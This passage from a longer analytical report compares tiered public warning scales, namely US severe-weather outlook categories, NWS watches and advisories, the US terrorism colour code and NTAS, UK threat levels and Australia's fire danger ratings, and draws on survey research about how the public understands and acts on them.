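This is a strict test, since five words can be ordered in 120 ways and a random answer would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. The four most common answers, given by 43 per cent of respondents, all put "marginal" and "slight" at the bottom, "enhanced" and "moderate" above them, and "high" at the top. They differ only in the order within each pair. For these respondents, the scale had three clear steps, the same number as before 2014.

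The survey probably makes public understanding look somewhat worse than it is. It had no "don't know" option, and anyone who skipped the question was recorded as giving a random order, which the researchers could not tell from a real answer. But random answers cannot explain the whole result, because they would not repeatedly produce the same two swaps. People who are good with numbers also usually got the order wrong. Ernst and colleagues estimate that respondents with the highest scores on a numeracy test had a 16 per cent chance of giving the official order, compared with 6 per cent for those with the lowest.

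Better words might help, but perhaps not enough to make five tiers distinct. Williams, Grundstein and So (2022), in *An Examination of the SPC's Convective Outlook Products and Risk Category System*, asked a representative sample to rate risk words already in common use. The ratings fell into three clusters, which they call low, medium and high. They doubt that any five words can convey five separate levels of risk.

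Bitterman, Krocak and colleagues surveyed 1,050 Spanish speakers in the United States for *Assessing Public Interpretation of Original and Linguist-Suggested SPC Risk Categories in Spanish* (2023). About half were asked to rank the Storm Prediction Center's own translations: *mínimo, leve, elevado, moderado, alto*. Of these, 0.81 per cent gave the official order, almost exactly what random guessing would produce. The main reason was that 62 per cent put *moderado* in the middle, where the centre had put *elevado*.

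The other half ranked a set that linguists had proposed: *mínimo, bajo, moderado, alto, extremo*. A third gave the intended order, and 63 per cent put *extremo* at the top. The choice of words can therefore make a large difference, though most people still got the order wrong. The sets were also designed differently, because the linguists could choose all five words together, whereas the centre had to fit new English names around old ones.

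The centre adopted the linguists' words, which created a new mismatch. *Moderado* is now the third level in Spanish, while "moderate" is the fourth in English, and *alto* is the fourth, while "high" is the fifth. Bitterman and colleagues say nobody yet knows what effect this has. A household that follows forecasts in both languages could easily conclude that the Spanish forecast is more serious, or that the forecasters disagree.

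### Replacing words with numbers

Krocak, Ripberger and colleagues tested numbers in a 2020 survey of 3,000 US adults. Participants imagined learning at 8 a.m. on a Saturday that their area faced a risk of tornadoes that evening. They rated from 0 to 100 how concerned they would be and how likely they would be to change their plans. Each person saw only one of 15 descriptions of the risk, so about 200 people rated each. The table shows the median ratings, with concern first and likelihood of changing plans second.

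| Description of the risk | Level 2 (slight, 5%) | Level 3 (enhanced, 15%) | Level 4 (moderate, 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 50 / 50 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 60 |
| Level only ("level 2 of 5") | 50 / 50 | 60 / 60 | 80 / 80 |
| Probability only | 20 / 25 | 37.5 / 30 | 50 / 50 |
| Word and level | 50 / 50 | 75 / 75 | 55 / 50 |
| Word and probability | 20 / 20 | 50 / 50 | 45 / 50 |

People who saw only the word were less inclined to change their plans for a "moderate" risk than for an "enhanced" one, although the chance of a tornado was twice as high for the moderate risk. When people saw only a level or a probability, their ratings rose in the right order. Adding a level to the word did not correct the mistake. The median rating for changing plans was 80 for "level 4 of 5" but only 50 for "a moderate risk (level 4 of 5)". People who see both apparently rely on the word.

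Numbers therefore make the order of the levels clear, at least for the three middle categories that the survey covered, but they don't settle how strongly people should react. People were far more concerned by the same forecast when it was given as "level 4 of 5" than as "a 30% chance". A level number, which Japan also attaches to its evacuation levels, doesn't give a probability, and "level 2 of 5" may sound much more likely than 5%. Krocak and colleagues ask whether concern should match the probability if fewer people would then respond. The answer depends on the ratio of the cost of acting to the loss it would prevent, so a 5% chance of a tornado may justify cancelling a picnic but not closing a hospital.

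Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues cite earlier research in which explicit probabilities improved understanding and decisions, but the benefit may not extend to everyone. When Krocak and colleagues combined words with probabilities, more numerate people gave median concern ratings of 10, 19 and 28 for the three levels, while less numerate people gave 19, 50 and 50. The less numerate group seems to have relied on the words even with the percentages beside them. Plain level numbers showed no such gap between the groups, so they are the safer choice for a general audience if the aim is only to convey order.

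Krocak and colleagues suggest showing only numbers on public websites and social media. They warn that television stations, schools and emergency managers have policies tied to the current words, so even a simple change would have wider consequences. The categories were still in place in 2026. FOX Weather's *NOAA's Storm Prediction Center debuts revamp to severe weather outlooks this season* reports that the centre added groups for how intense storms could be and left the five-category scale unchanged. The broadcaster calls the categories levels 1 to 5.

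### Where colour helps

People order the outlook's colours somewhat better than its words, except at the top. In Ernst and colleagues' survey, 11.7 per cent of respondents gave the official order of green, yellow, orange, red, magenta, while 15.9 per cent reversed the last two. Among the Spanish speakers, 67 per cent placed red highest. In Williams and colleagues' interviews, 19 participants (63 per cent) also thought red more threatening than magenta. This mistake could be more harmful than confusing "marginal" with "slight", because it makes the most dangerous category look like the second most dangerous.

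There is some disagreement over whether colours help people rank the words correctly. Williams and colleagues surveyed undergraduates and found that 67 per cent ranked the categories more accurately once they saw the colours too. The share who gave the full official order rose by 35 percentage points to almost 40 per cent. They recommend keeping words, colours and numbers together. Krocak and colleagues note in their review that an earlier study found no consistent improvement. The 2020 survey suggests that a confusing word can cancel out the benefit of a number.

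The difference in task may explain much of this. A student who sees all five coloured labels together can sort them by colour and ignore the words. People who hear "moderate risk" on the radio have neither the colours nor the other labels to compare it with. Extra cues are useful on a map, but wording that people will repeat without the map has to make sense alone.

The way colours are displayed can also change how much risk people perceive. Reed (2024), in *The effect of modifying the Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlook scale*, showed 1,409 US adults the same forecast with either separate bands of colour or a continuous gradient. Participants perceived more risk with the gradient.

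### Watch, warning and advisory

The National Weather Service also uses the words "watch," "warning" and "advisory" in its alerts, and no single ranking fits all three. Its *June 2020 Update* (2020) defines a "watch" as meaning that a significant event is possible and a "warning" as meaning that one is happening or about to happen. An "advisory" means that a less significant event is happening or about to happen. A warning therefore differs from a watch in certainty and from an advisory in severity, while an advisory concerns an event that is more certain than one under a watch but less serious.

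The National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification Proposal* calls "advisory" the least understood of the terms and says that people often confuse it with "watch". A handout on the change (National Weather Service, 2023) lists questions that the word raises, including "Is this as bad as a Warning?" and "What are you advising me to do?" The second question has little to do with ranking. "Advisory" implies advice, but people cannot tell from the label what the advice is.

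The proposed solution has only two tiers, a watch that would mean "prepare" and a warning that would mean "take action". For lesser hazards, forecasters would write a plain headline that begins with the hazard in capitals, such as "HEAT: Heat index values up to 100F until 4PM". People would still get the information without a separate tier for minor hazards, an option that designers may overlook. The wording is not yet ideal. The heat headline gives no instruction, and readers have to know how a heat index of 100 would affect them.

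Two tiers will not remove all confusion either. Ernst and colleagues cite studies in which the share of people who understood tornado warnings ranged from 47 per cent in some regions and racial groups to around 90 per cent.

Progress has been slow. The National Weather Service's *Planned Major Change to NWS' Hazard Messaging Headlines* (2021) gave 2024 as the earliest date for the change, and its *Soliciting Comments on Transition to Plain Language Headlines within NWS Alerting System* (2023) moved that to 2025. WYDaily's *National Weather Service Revises Watches, Warnings and Advisories for Cold* (2024) reported that the service renamed its wind chill alerts in October 2024, including advisories, the tier it intended to abolish. As of April 2026, the service's *Advisory & Special Weather Statement transitioning to plain language* described the new headlines and their benefits but gave no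 start date.

Canada, by contrast, has kept all three terms: warning, advisory and watch. Since 26 November 2025, each of these alerts has also carried a colour, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Colour-coded weather alerts* (2025). Yellow alerts are the most common and cover moderate, local or short-lived effects. Orange and red are the higher levels. Stopping at red avoids the confusion over magenta. But three words and three colours allow nine combinations, and it is unclear whether an orange watch should worry people more than a yellow warning.

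The colour also combines two quantities, the expected impact and forecasters' confidence in the forecast, as Instant Weather's *BIG CHANGES Coming to Environment Canada's Alerts Beginning Today* (2025) explains. The experiment in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (2023) presented 550 UK residents with two amber warnings, one for weather that was likely to have moderate effects and one for weather that was unlikely but could have severe ones. Someone who sees only the colour cannot tell these apart. Canada deals with this by printing both ratings in the alert. The sample headed "Orange Warning - Blizzard" in Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Weather Alerts* lists both as high.

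Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the Canadian colours change what people do, though there has been plenty of opportunity for one. Q107's *What Canada's colour-coded heat warnings mean as temperatures soar* reports that millions of Canadians were under yellow and orange alerts during a heat dome in the summer of 2026.

### Ranking a label and acting on it

Almost everything known about these labels comes from rankings, ratings and stated intentions. In their review, Krocak and colleagues found strong evidence that emergency managers and broadcasters use the convective outlook, but little more than anecdotal evidence on whether members of the public use it to make decisions. Similarly, few experiments on signal words observe whether people take the recommended precautions, such as wearing gloves.

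People can rank a label correctly and still respond badly. Broadcasters told researchers that "moderate" and "high" outlooks are extremely rare in some parts of the United States, and that forecasters have never issued them in others. In those places, a "slight" risk can mean a very significant day of severe weather. A resident who knows that "slight" is the second-lowest of five categories may therefore do nothing.

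More accurate information can improve people's understanding of a warning without improving their decisions. In experiments with US tornado warnings, people who saw probabilities understood the likelihood of a tornado better, and trusted the warning more, than people who saw only the outline of the warned area. But when the outline marked a 10 per cent chance, those who saw probabilities made fewer correct decisions about sheltering at the low end of the range. Ten per cent sounds small to someone who has not weighed an hour in the basement against the danger of staying upstairs in a tornado. People given a better word or a number still have to make that comparison, but a call to action can make it unnecessary. Some agencies put a call to action in the label, as Australia does with "Watch and Act".

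## The US terrorism colour code and its replacement

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government introduced a terrorism warning scale with five labels and five colours but no instructions for the public. President George W. Bush created it through the White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002), which named it the Homeland Security Advisory System, though most people knew it as the colour code.

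Under the directive, the attorney general chose the level after consulting the president's homeland security adviser. The secretary of homeland security later took over the decision, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System*. The level was supposed to reflect how likely an attack was and how grave it would be. Officials had to weigh whether the intelligence was credible, corroborated and specific, and whether an attack was imminent, but they set the level by judgement, not by numerical thresholds.

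The scale was binding on federal agencies and voluntary for everyone else. Each agency had to plan its own protective measures for every level, implement them when the level changed and report to the president on its plans each year. The directive also listed general measures for agencies to consider at each level, in addition to those listed for the levels below.

| Colour and label | Stated risk | Examples of measures to consider | Use, 2002 to 2011 |
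|---|---|---|---|
| Green, low | Low | Train staff and rehearse plans | Never |
| Blue, guarded | General | Check emergency communications | Never |
| Yellow, elevated | Significant | Watch critical locations more closely | The usual national level |
| Orange, high | High | Restrict access to threatened sites; consider cancelling public events | Five times nationwide, three times for particular sectors |
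| Red, severe | Severe | Restrict transport; close public buildings | Once, for three days, for flights from the UK |

The risk descriptions did little to explain the labels. "High" meant a high risk and "severe" a severe one, and the list did not show how much worse a "significant" risk was than a "general" one. The bottom of the scale was also hard to use from the start. The directive declared that the country would remain at risk of attack for the foreseeable future, so officials had little reason ever to announce that the risk was low.

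### How the level rose and fell

A chronology by the Department of Homeland Security gives the official reason for each change. The first rise to orange came on 10 September 2002, after a captured al-Qaeda operative described attacks planned for the anniversary of 11 September. Four more nationwide rises followed, including one for the invasion of Iraq and one for the winter holidays of 2003. Each lasted 10 to 30 days.

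The last nationwide orange alert ended on 9 January 2004. After that, the department raised the level only for parts of the economy: financial firms in and around New York and Washington in 2004, mass transit in 2005 and aviation in 2006. The rest of the country stayed at yellow for more than seven years, until the government abolished the scale.

Officials raised the level for different reasons. In July 2005 they moved mass transit to orange on the day of the London bombings, although they had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. In August 2006, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners, they raised flights from the UK to red, partly to match Britain's alert level, and all other commercial flights to orange, partly to deter copycats. Travellers could not tell from the colour which reason applied.

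The department gave two kinds of reason for lowering the level. Sometimes a risky date had passed, such as the anniversary, the end of the Hajj or Memorial Day. In the financial and transit cases, it pointed instead to new security measures that would remain after the alert. This second reason has little to do with the danger, and it suggests that officials found it easiest to end an alert once they had made much of the extra protection permanent.

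Officials lowered the level for flights from the UK from red to orange after three days, but left aviation as a whole at orange and kept the ban on liquids in hand luggage. The Associated Press (2009) reported that the level had not changed since 2006. In November 2010 the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* web page still listed yellow for the nation and orange for airlines. The levels therefore stayed the same for nearly five years, from August 2006 to April 2011. Alerts tied to an anniversary or a holiday have an obvious end point, but the alert over the airline plot had none.

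### What a rise to orange cost

Cities had to decide for themselves what orange meant. According to the Congressional Research Service, some cancelled police leave, added port patrols, switched on surveillance cameras and checked bridges and shopping centres. A US Conference of Mayors survey of 145 cities put the extra cost at 70 million dollars a week. At that rate, the 30 days of orange around the invasion of Iraq cost about 300 million dollars. Random car searches at Atlanta's airport reportedly cost 180,000 dollars a month.

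These figures are rough. GAO (2004), the auditing arm of Congress, collected costs for the orange periods but cautioned that they did not include everything agencies and local governments had spent. The figures also leave out lost business. Some schools cancelled trips to Washington, and the mayor of Philadelphia refused a federal request to close a street beside Independence Hall because of the effect on traffic and tourism.

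Local officials had to pay for the response to a change in the alert level, but they were not reliably informed of it. Police chiefs in Delaware and Maine told a Senate committee in 2003 that they had learned of changes in the level from the news media. In Portland, Maine, the official notice arrived eight hours after the television report.

Cities and airports paid much of the cost of an orange alert, but federal officials decided how long it lasted. This may explain why those officials kept warnings in place, while the local governments facing Hurricane Alicia held theirs back. A mayor has to answer for the cost of an unnecessary evacuation. Federal officials who leave the terrorism level alone face mostly complaints about overtime, but they have to answer for an attack that comes just after they lower it.

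It was also difficult to prove that an alert had been unnecessary. If the country spent three weeks at orange and no attack came, the warning may have been a false alarm, or the added security may have deterred the attackers. Without a way to tell these two cases apart, nobody could calculate the positive predictive value of an orange alert. The Department of Homeland Security therefore lacked the records that eventually show when a flood agency warns too often.

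### The 2009 task force

By 2004 the scale had critics in Congress. Christopher Shays, who chaired a House subcommittee hearing on it that year (*Homeland Security Advisory System*), said it seemed to be "losing both its credibility and its audience". In 2009 Janet Napolitano, the new secretary of homeland security, asked a task force of 17 mayors, governors, police chiefs and security specialists to review the scale.

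The task force found indifference to the scale at best and, at worst, "a disturbing lack of public confidence", according to the summary of its report reprinted on Security Debrief, a security policy website. But it thought the scale had worked reasonably well for institutions. Thousands of government agencies, police forces, fire departments and companies had written plans for the different levels, and the task force considered this planning the system's main success.

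The finding on public confidence was a judgement by experienced people, which is weaker evidence than a survey or a record of what the public did. The contrast between the two audiences is still plausible, because police departments had extra things to do when the level rose from yellow to orange and most households did not. The Red Cross tried to fill this gap with its own advice for each level, which Maryland adopted, and the department eventually put a page of guidance for citizens on its website. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in its article *National Terrorism Threat Level* that yellow and orange hardly differed in meaning for the public.

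The lack of confidence may have had causes other than too many tiers. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-9/11 National Threat Notification Efforts* (2005) attributes it to poor coordination among federal agencies and inconsistent messages about threats, which would reduce confidence in a scale with any number of tiers.

The task force recommended reducing the five levels to three, with "guarded" as the new baseline. It reasoned that the country would always be on guard, so lower levels had no purpose. Nobody had ever declared green or blue, so the change would mainly have corrected a misleading label, because a level that applies every day for years is not "elevated" in any ordinary sense.

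The task force split evenly on colours. Half the members thought colour-coded alerts were clear, powerful and easily understood, and wanted to keep them as one part of a warning. The other half thought the colours had lost so much credibility that the government should abandon them. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), Fran Townsend, one of the two chairs, told the council that members had divided over whether to keep any graded scale at all, coloured or not. The recommendation of three levels therefore applied only if the government kept a scale, and half the task force may have preferred to have no levels.

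Members agreed much more about how to lower the level. They wrote that "the escalators need to run both ways" and acknowledged that the department found this institutionally difficult. They proposed that any raised level return to "guarded" within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. William Webster, the other chair, said the burden should fall on those who wanted to keep an alert. The same officials would still make the decision, but an alert would end if they did nothing.

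The colours conveyed little by then, as one exchange at the council's meeting shows. Harold Schaitberger, a council member and president of the firefighters' union, said he believed New York, Washington and probably most big cities had been at a permanent orange since 2001. Webster replied that most of the country was still at yellow.

### Two alerts and an expiry date

Napolitano went further than the task force and ended the colour code. Its replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, began on 20 April 2011, according to a timeline published by KVIA, a Texas television station. It had two types of alert and no permanent level, so normally no alert would be in force.

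The Department of Homeland Security's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* defines both types of alert. An "elevated" alert warns of a credible threat whose timing and location are known only in general terms. An "imminent" alert warns of a credible, specific and impending threat, or of an attack under way. The two differ in how much officials know and how soon an attack may come, and neither label describes how severe it would be. The department also reused the word "elevated" from the old scale, where it had described the ordinary state of the country for nine years. Now it was supposed to mean that the government had credible information about a plot.

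An alert could name the region, type of transport or infrastructure at risk and list steps for people to take. Each would carry an expiry date. According to Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*, the secretary can extend, amend or cancel an alert before that date if the threat changes. This is close to what the task force wanted, although the department sets a date for each alert instead of applying a standard 15 days.

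Under the Department of Homeland Security's *NTAS Process* (2011), a counterterrorism board meets to review the threat before an alert is issued. Department leaders and other agencies then discuss it, and the secretary makes the final decision after a recommendation. This fixed procedure was an improvement on the old system's improvised practices, and it also gave many people the chance to object.

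### A lower tier returns

The department issued nothing under the new system for more than four years. It issued no alert even in April 2013, when police were searching for the Boston Marathon bombers, although the definition of an imminent alert covers an attack under way. In December 2015 the department confirmed that it had never issued an alert of either kind and said that no threat had met the criteria.

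The department then added a third category, the *bulletin*, for general trends and developments that did not justify an alert. A bulletin describes the issue and the government's response, and suggests how the public can help. The department had issued similar messages under the colour code in September and November 2003, when it gave general warnings about al-Qaeda without changing the level. The 2011 system had no formal category for such messages.

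Since then, all the department's notices appear to have been bulletins. Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert due to recent acts of targeted violence* reports the seventh bulletin since January 2021. After the last of that series expired in November 2023, the department issued none for 19 months, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025). The next came on 22 June 2025, the day after US strikes on Iran. The department stated explicitly in 2015 that it had never issued an elevated or imminent alert, and there is no sign that it issued one between then and October 2026.

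The bulletin suggests that the government removed too much from the lower end of the scale in 2011. Officials often want to share general concerns, but both alerts required a credible threat. The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS Issues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin Amid Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025) says that there were no specific credible threats against the country at the time, so the department could not have used the system for that warning under the 2011 rules.

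The unused alerts are a different problem, because adding tiers below them does not make officials use them. *13 years later still* reports that Caryn Wagner, who led a committee on homeland security intelligence, asked whether the system was so narrowly drawn that it would probably never be used. Her question followed an exercise about a threat to the US financial sector, in which all the participants opposed telling the public. One likely reason is that a public warning also reaches the attackers, and a more specific warning reveals more of what the authorities know.

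Others regard the lack of alerts as intended. A letter published as Federal News Network's *Jeh Johnson wrong on DHS terror alert system* argues that alerts were always meant to be extraordinarily rare, if used at all, because officials could share information in intelligence bulletins, conference calls and press conferences. This is reasonable for police and companies, but members of the public are not on the conference calls, and a tier whose threshold no event has crossed in 15 years is of little use to them.

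### When a warning expires

Expiry dates prevented another five-year orange alert, but they don't prevent officials from renewing a warning repeatedly. The seventh bulletin reported by Security Magazine replaced one that was about to expire, and it described a threat that "continues".

They also create a new ambiguity, because a warning can be absent for several reasons. The Department of Homeland Security's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) on Iran expired on 22 September 2025, and the department did not issue a new one when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), an opinion article, argued that the risk of retaliation was at least as great as in the previous June. According to a notice on the system's website, the site had not been updated since 17 February because of a lapse in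 federal funding. An expert quoted by Salon (2026) doubted that the lapse explained the lack of a new bulletin, and Talcott (2026), in *‘A lack of consistency’*, reported disagreement within the administration about how to handle warnings.

A resident who checked the website that week could not tell whether officials had judged the danger low, were still arguing about it or were not at work. A permanent level has the same weakness if nobody reviews it. The airline level, for example, did not change for years. But a system that is normally silent needs another way to show that officials are monitoring the threat, such as a dated statement that no alert is in force.

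Few readers would know from the labels which notices belong to the public system. Security Magazine's headline calls a bulletin an "alert", and HSToday does the same with the notice of June 2025. Agencies also use "bulletin" for intelligence notices. Talcott found that the administration had issued bulletins about lone attackers and cyber attacks in the same weeks when others were asking why there was no bulletin. In September 2026 ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026) reported another, which warned that foreign terrorist groups were still encouraging attacks.

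### Threat levels and response levels in the United Kingdom

Britain, whose levels are a partial model for one of the emergency scales proposed for AI, has separate scales for threat and response. The five threat levels (low, moderate, substantial, severe and critical) describe only how likely an attack is. The three response levels guide security at government buildings and other important sites. In the government's published guidance, the two scales correspond as follows.

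| Threat level | Response level | Security measures |
|---|---|---|
| Low, moderate | Normal | Routine protection |
| Substantial, severe | Heightened | Additional measures that a site can sustain |
| Critical | Exceptional | Maximum protection against a specific threat |

Managers also consider how vulnerable their own site is, so two buildings may take different measures at the same response level.

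Britain has more threat levels than the three it would need just to direct guards. The extra levels let analysts report a change in the danger without altering security everywhere. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a body of intelligence and police specialists, sets the national threat level independently of ministers. Between November 2019 and February 2022 it moved the level between substantial and severe five times, three of them downward. Both levels call for a heightened response, so sites did not have to change their response level each time. Analysts may find it easier to lower a threat level when doing so does not also remove protection. In the American system, any change of colour required federal agencies to change their measures.

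The British scale has unused tiers as well. The main national level stayed at substantial or above from 2006, when the government began to publish it, to 2022. The government has raised it to critical only four times, once in 2006, once in 2007 and twice in 2017, and for only a few days each time. Both countries recognised that their highest measures were hard to sustain, and the American directive says so about red.

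MI5, the UK's domestic security service, tells the public to remain vigilant at all five threat levels and explains that the levels do not in themselves require a specific response. Publishing the level keeps people informed, but a rise from substantial to severe gives British commuters no more to do than a rise from yellow to orange gave American commuters.

Security staff can use a vague label because the details are in a plan they have already written and rehearsed. A guard at a power station knows which gates to close when the response becomes "heightened", and can work at that level for years once the measures are routine. A family has no such plan, so it needs to be told where the danger is, what to do and when the warning will end. It learns nothing from a level that never changes. In 2008 the Congressional Research Service described an option that would separate the two audiences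 by keeping the five levels for federal agencies and warning everyone else through public statements with no level attached.

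## Australia's fire danger ratings and bushfire warnings

Australia has two public scales for bushfires. Fire danger ratings forecast how bad a fire could be if one started, while bushfire warnings concern fires already burning. In September 2022, after two national surveys and 48 focus groups, fire agencies cut the ratings from six levels to four and gave each level its own call to action. The warnings still have three levels, and the middle one is still called "Watch and Act", which many people find contradictory.

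### What a rating measures

A fire danger rating describes how dangerous a fire would be if one started. According to *Australian Fire Danger Ratings*, a guide from South Australia's Country Fire Service, residents should use the rating as an early trigger for their plans, but it does not predict how likely a fire is. A day with a very high rating may therefore pass without any fire.

The ratings began as a tool for firefighters. In *Introduction to the Australian Fire Danger Rating System*, Hollis, Matthews and Fox-Hughes trace them to A. G. McArthur, who studied experimental fires in the 1950s and graded the difficulty of putting them out as nil, low, moderate, high, very high or extreme. He later tied the grades to the weather through an index from 1 to 100. A score of 100 stood for a hypothetical worst case in summer, with a temperature of 35°C, humidity of 10 per cent, wind of 45 km/h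 and an average summer drought. Authorities came to use the same ratings to ban outdoor fires and to tell the public when to prepare.

### Six levels after Black Saturday

On 7 February 2009, known as Black Saturday, bushfires in Victoria killed 173 people. A royal commission suggested that the agencies consider a new level above "extreme", which was then the highest. The agencies held a three-day workshop in August, reached national agreement in early September and aimed to have the new scale ready by 1 October. The National Bushfire Warnings Taskforce's *Australia's revised arrangements for bushfire advice and alerts* (2009) lists six levels, with a call to action for each.

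| Level in 2009 | Index | Main call to action |
|---|---|---|
| Low-moderate | 0–11 | Prepare your family and property; practise your plan |
| High | 12–24 | The same |
| Very high | 25–49 | Leave early, or stay only if your home is well prepared and you can defend it |
| Severe | 50–74 | The same; if in doubt, leave |
| Extreme | 75–99 | The same, but stay only if your home is also built to withstand fire |
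| Catastrophic ("Code Red" in Victoria) | 100+ | Leave, preferably the night before |

The levels differed more in expected damage than in what people should do. The agencies expected a fire to destroy some homes on a severe day, hundreds on an extreme day and thousands on a catastrophic one. But a household had only about three options: prepare, decide whether to leave or defend the house, or leave regardless. If each level must change some action, three levels would have been nearly enough for most households.

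### What people knew about the six levels

In 2018 the Country Fire Service hired Metrix, a research consultancy, to find out how people understood the scale and what should replace it. Kington's *Social Research Summary* reports the results, starting with an online survey of 5,430 people in September 2018. About 93 per cent recognised the ratings when prompted, but only 37 per cent used them to plan their days in summer, and 34 per cent had ever acted on one.

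*National Fire Danger Rating and Multi Hazard Warning System Social Research* (2019), a companion report on New South Wales, found that 52 per cent of respondents thought a rating predicts how likely a fire is, while only 39 per cent chose the correct description. This mistake can lead people to do the wrong thing. More than half of the focus-group participants thought the top rating meant that a fire was already burning in the area, and some Victorians regarded Code Red as a "too late" code, at which it was best to stay put. The agencies meant that people should leave before any fire starts.

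Respondents also chose, from a list, the actions they thought each rating required. The share who chose correctly was 56 per cent for low-moderate and high, 24 per cent for very high and severe, 33 per cent for extreme and 72 per cent for catastrophic. People knew what to do at the ends of the scale much better than in the middle. One likely reason is that the instructions at the ends were simple, while those in the middle depended on how well the household had prepared its home.

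The 72 per cent probably overstates how ready people were to leave, because recognising an answer in a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted. In the focus groups, only a minority connected the top rating with leaving. Most of those who knew the advice ignored it, because no evacuation centre opens when there is no fire or because the risk did not seem real.

### Merged levels and the midpoint effect

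Metrix held the focus groups in October and November 2018, with 340 people from areas of low, medium and high risk. Most participants said six levels were too many to remember. They grouped severe with extreme as "bad", and high with very high as "okay". One participant in Dungog, a town in New South Wales, complained that there were too many levels for a road sign and added, "People want to know if they can do something or not."

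Participants then designed their own scales. A minority began with five or six levels, but nearly all of them cut these to three or four when they could not name a different action for each. They would accept more than four only if every level had its own clear action.

Almost nobody in the groups thought a rating required action until the arrow passed the middle of the dial, which may be called a *midpoint effect*. More than two-thirds said they would at most stay alert in the lower half of the scale, from low-moderate to very high. All agreed that severe and extreme called for action, though they were unsure what to do. On the Victorian sign, a gap separated Code Red from the other levels, and more than half of the participants took this to mean that they needed to act only at Code Red.

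This effect is the main argument for four levels instead of three. Metrix reported that most people would be unlikely to respond to a three-level scale until it reached the third level, and that a fourth level prompted them to act earlier. The geometry of the dial makes this plausible. If all levels are the same size and people respond only to those entirely above the middle, they will act on the top one of three levels, two of four, two of five or three of six. These make up 33, 50, 40 and 50 per cent of the dial. A fourth level therefore helps, a fifth loses some of the benefit and a sixth restores it.

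But a household's safety depends on how dangerous conditions are when it acts, not on where the arrow points. If the top level of a three-level scale started in the same weather as the third level of a four-level scale, people would act equally early under both. The three-level scale would then lack a separate level for days when everyone should leave. That is a better argument for the fourth level than the midpoint effect, because leaving regardless is a different action from deciding whether to stay.

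The evidence for the effect also consists of what people said when shown dials. Nobody gave different groups scales with different numbers of levels and then recorded when they acted. The 2018 survey is a partial check, because it asked people who had acted on a rating which level had last prompted them. About two in five named very high or a lower level. Low ratings are far more common than high ones, so people may still ignore most of them, but some people clearly do act on ratings in the lower half of the scale.

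### How strong is the evidence for four levels?

Kington lists "four levels" among the features that the research strongly showed the community preferred. In the third stage of the work, an online survey of 5,408 people in May and June 2019, 63 per cent chose a "four-stage semicircle". This result doesn't show a preference for four levels, because the alternatives were a four-stage triangle and a four-stage rectangle. A steering group of agency staff had already settled on four levels because they wanted to include an "out of scale" level and to respect the findings of the 2009 royal commission.

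The large survey supports the shape of the sign but provides no evidence on the number of levels. That evidence comes from the focus groups, where more than half of the participants chose four levels and under half chose three. This result strongly supports having fewer than five levels, at least among the public, but only weakly supports four over three. The 340 participants also discussed the question in groups, so their choices were not independent.

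All the design findings also reflect preferences. Respondents chose the shapes, colours and messages they thought would encourage them to act, but nobody tested whether they understood the finished design better than the old one. The researchers were wary of following preferences too closely. For example, 53 per cent of respondents wanted ratings to change through the day, while 35 per cent wanted a single daily rating, but the researchers warned that changing ratings within a day could make the existing confusion worse.

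### How "catastrophic" stayed at the top

Metrix proposed the names low, moderate, high and extreme. In the 2019 survey, people ranked their three favourite names for the top level, and 65 per cent included "extreme", compared with 51 per cent for "severe" and 50 per cent for "catastrophic". Participants in the focus groups had objected that "catastrophic" was too long to read from a moving car, was hard for tourists and people with limited English, and sounded like fear-mongering. They did not like "Code Red" much better because it sounded American and suggested that the fire had already happened.

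The agencies nevertheless chose "catastrophic", and none seems to have published a reason. The proposed names had also been approved in principle in a consultation with 181 people at 90 agencies and industry bodies.

Survey respondents were more divided than the headline figure suggests. If the bars in the researchers' chart follow the order of its labels, "catastrophic" was the most common first choice, at 28 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for "extreme". More people found "extreme" acceptable, however, as one would expect if "catastrophic" is a divisive word. In South Australia, the two names were almost equally acceptable.

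The history of the labels suggests another explanation. The 2009 royal commission had proposed a level above "extreme", and by September 2022 "extreme" had been the second-highest level for almost thirteen years. If it had become the top level again, people who remembered the old scale might have thought there was still a higher one. This is speculation, but it fits the steering group's wish to respect the commission's findings.

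### The 2022 scale

The new scale took effect on 1 September 2022, eight years after the federal government made the redesign a national priority, according to The New Daily's *Why Australia's fire danger rating system is undergoing a major overhaul*. The instructions below come from *The changing look of fire danger ratings*, published before the launch.

| Level and colour | Call to action | What Metrix had proposed for the same position |
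|---|---|---|
| Moderate (green) | Plan and prepare | Low: prepare so you know what to do if a fire starts |
| High (yellow) | Be ready to act | Moderate: be ready to act |
| Extreme (orange) | Take action now to protect life and property | High: take action |
| Catastrophic (red) | For your survival, leave bushfire risk areas | Extreme: leave high-risk area |

The agencies largely kept the proposed instructions but attached a stronger word to each. "High" now means "be ready", whereas in the proposal it meant "act". The agencies dropped "low", "very high" and "severe" from the 2009 signs and kept the other four names in their old order. Victoria also gave up "Code Red", according to Emergency Management Victoria. These changes spared people from learning new words and removed two levels whose instructions had been almost the same as those for "extreme".

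If the midpoint effect still operates, the new instructions suit it fairly well, because the two levels in the lower half call for preparation and the two in the upper half call for protective action. But people who ignore the lower half will skip the preparation, and by the time the arrow reaches "catastrophic" it will be too late to clear gutters or agree on a destination. Green may encourage people to ignore the lower half, since all the focus-group participants took the colour to mean very little danger or none.

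The wording of the lower levels could also be more distinct. The National Emergency Management Agency's *Knowing The Australian Fire Danger Ratings Could Save Your Life* gives the instruction for "high" as "Prepare to act", which is hard to tell apart from "Plan and prepare". The instruction for "extreme", "Take action now", is urgent but does not specify what to do, so a family needs to have a plan already. A visitor with no plan could follow only the instruction for "catastrophic".

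### "No Rating" and stale signs

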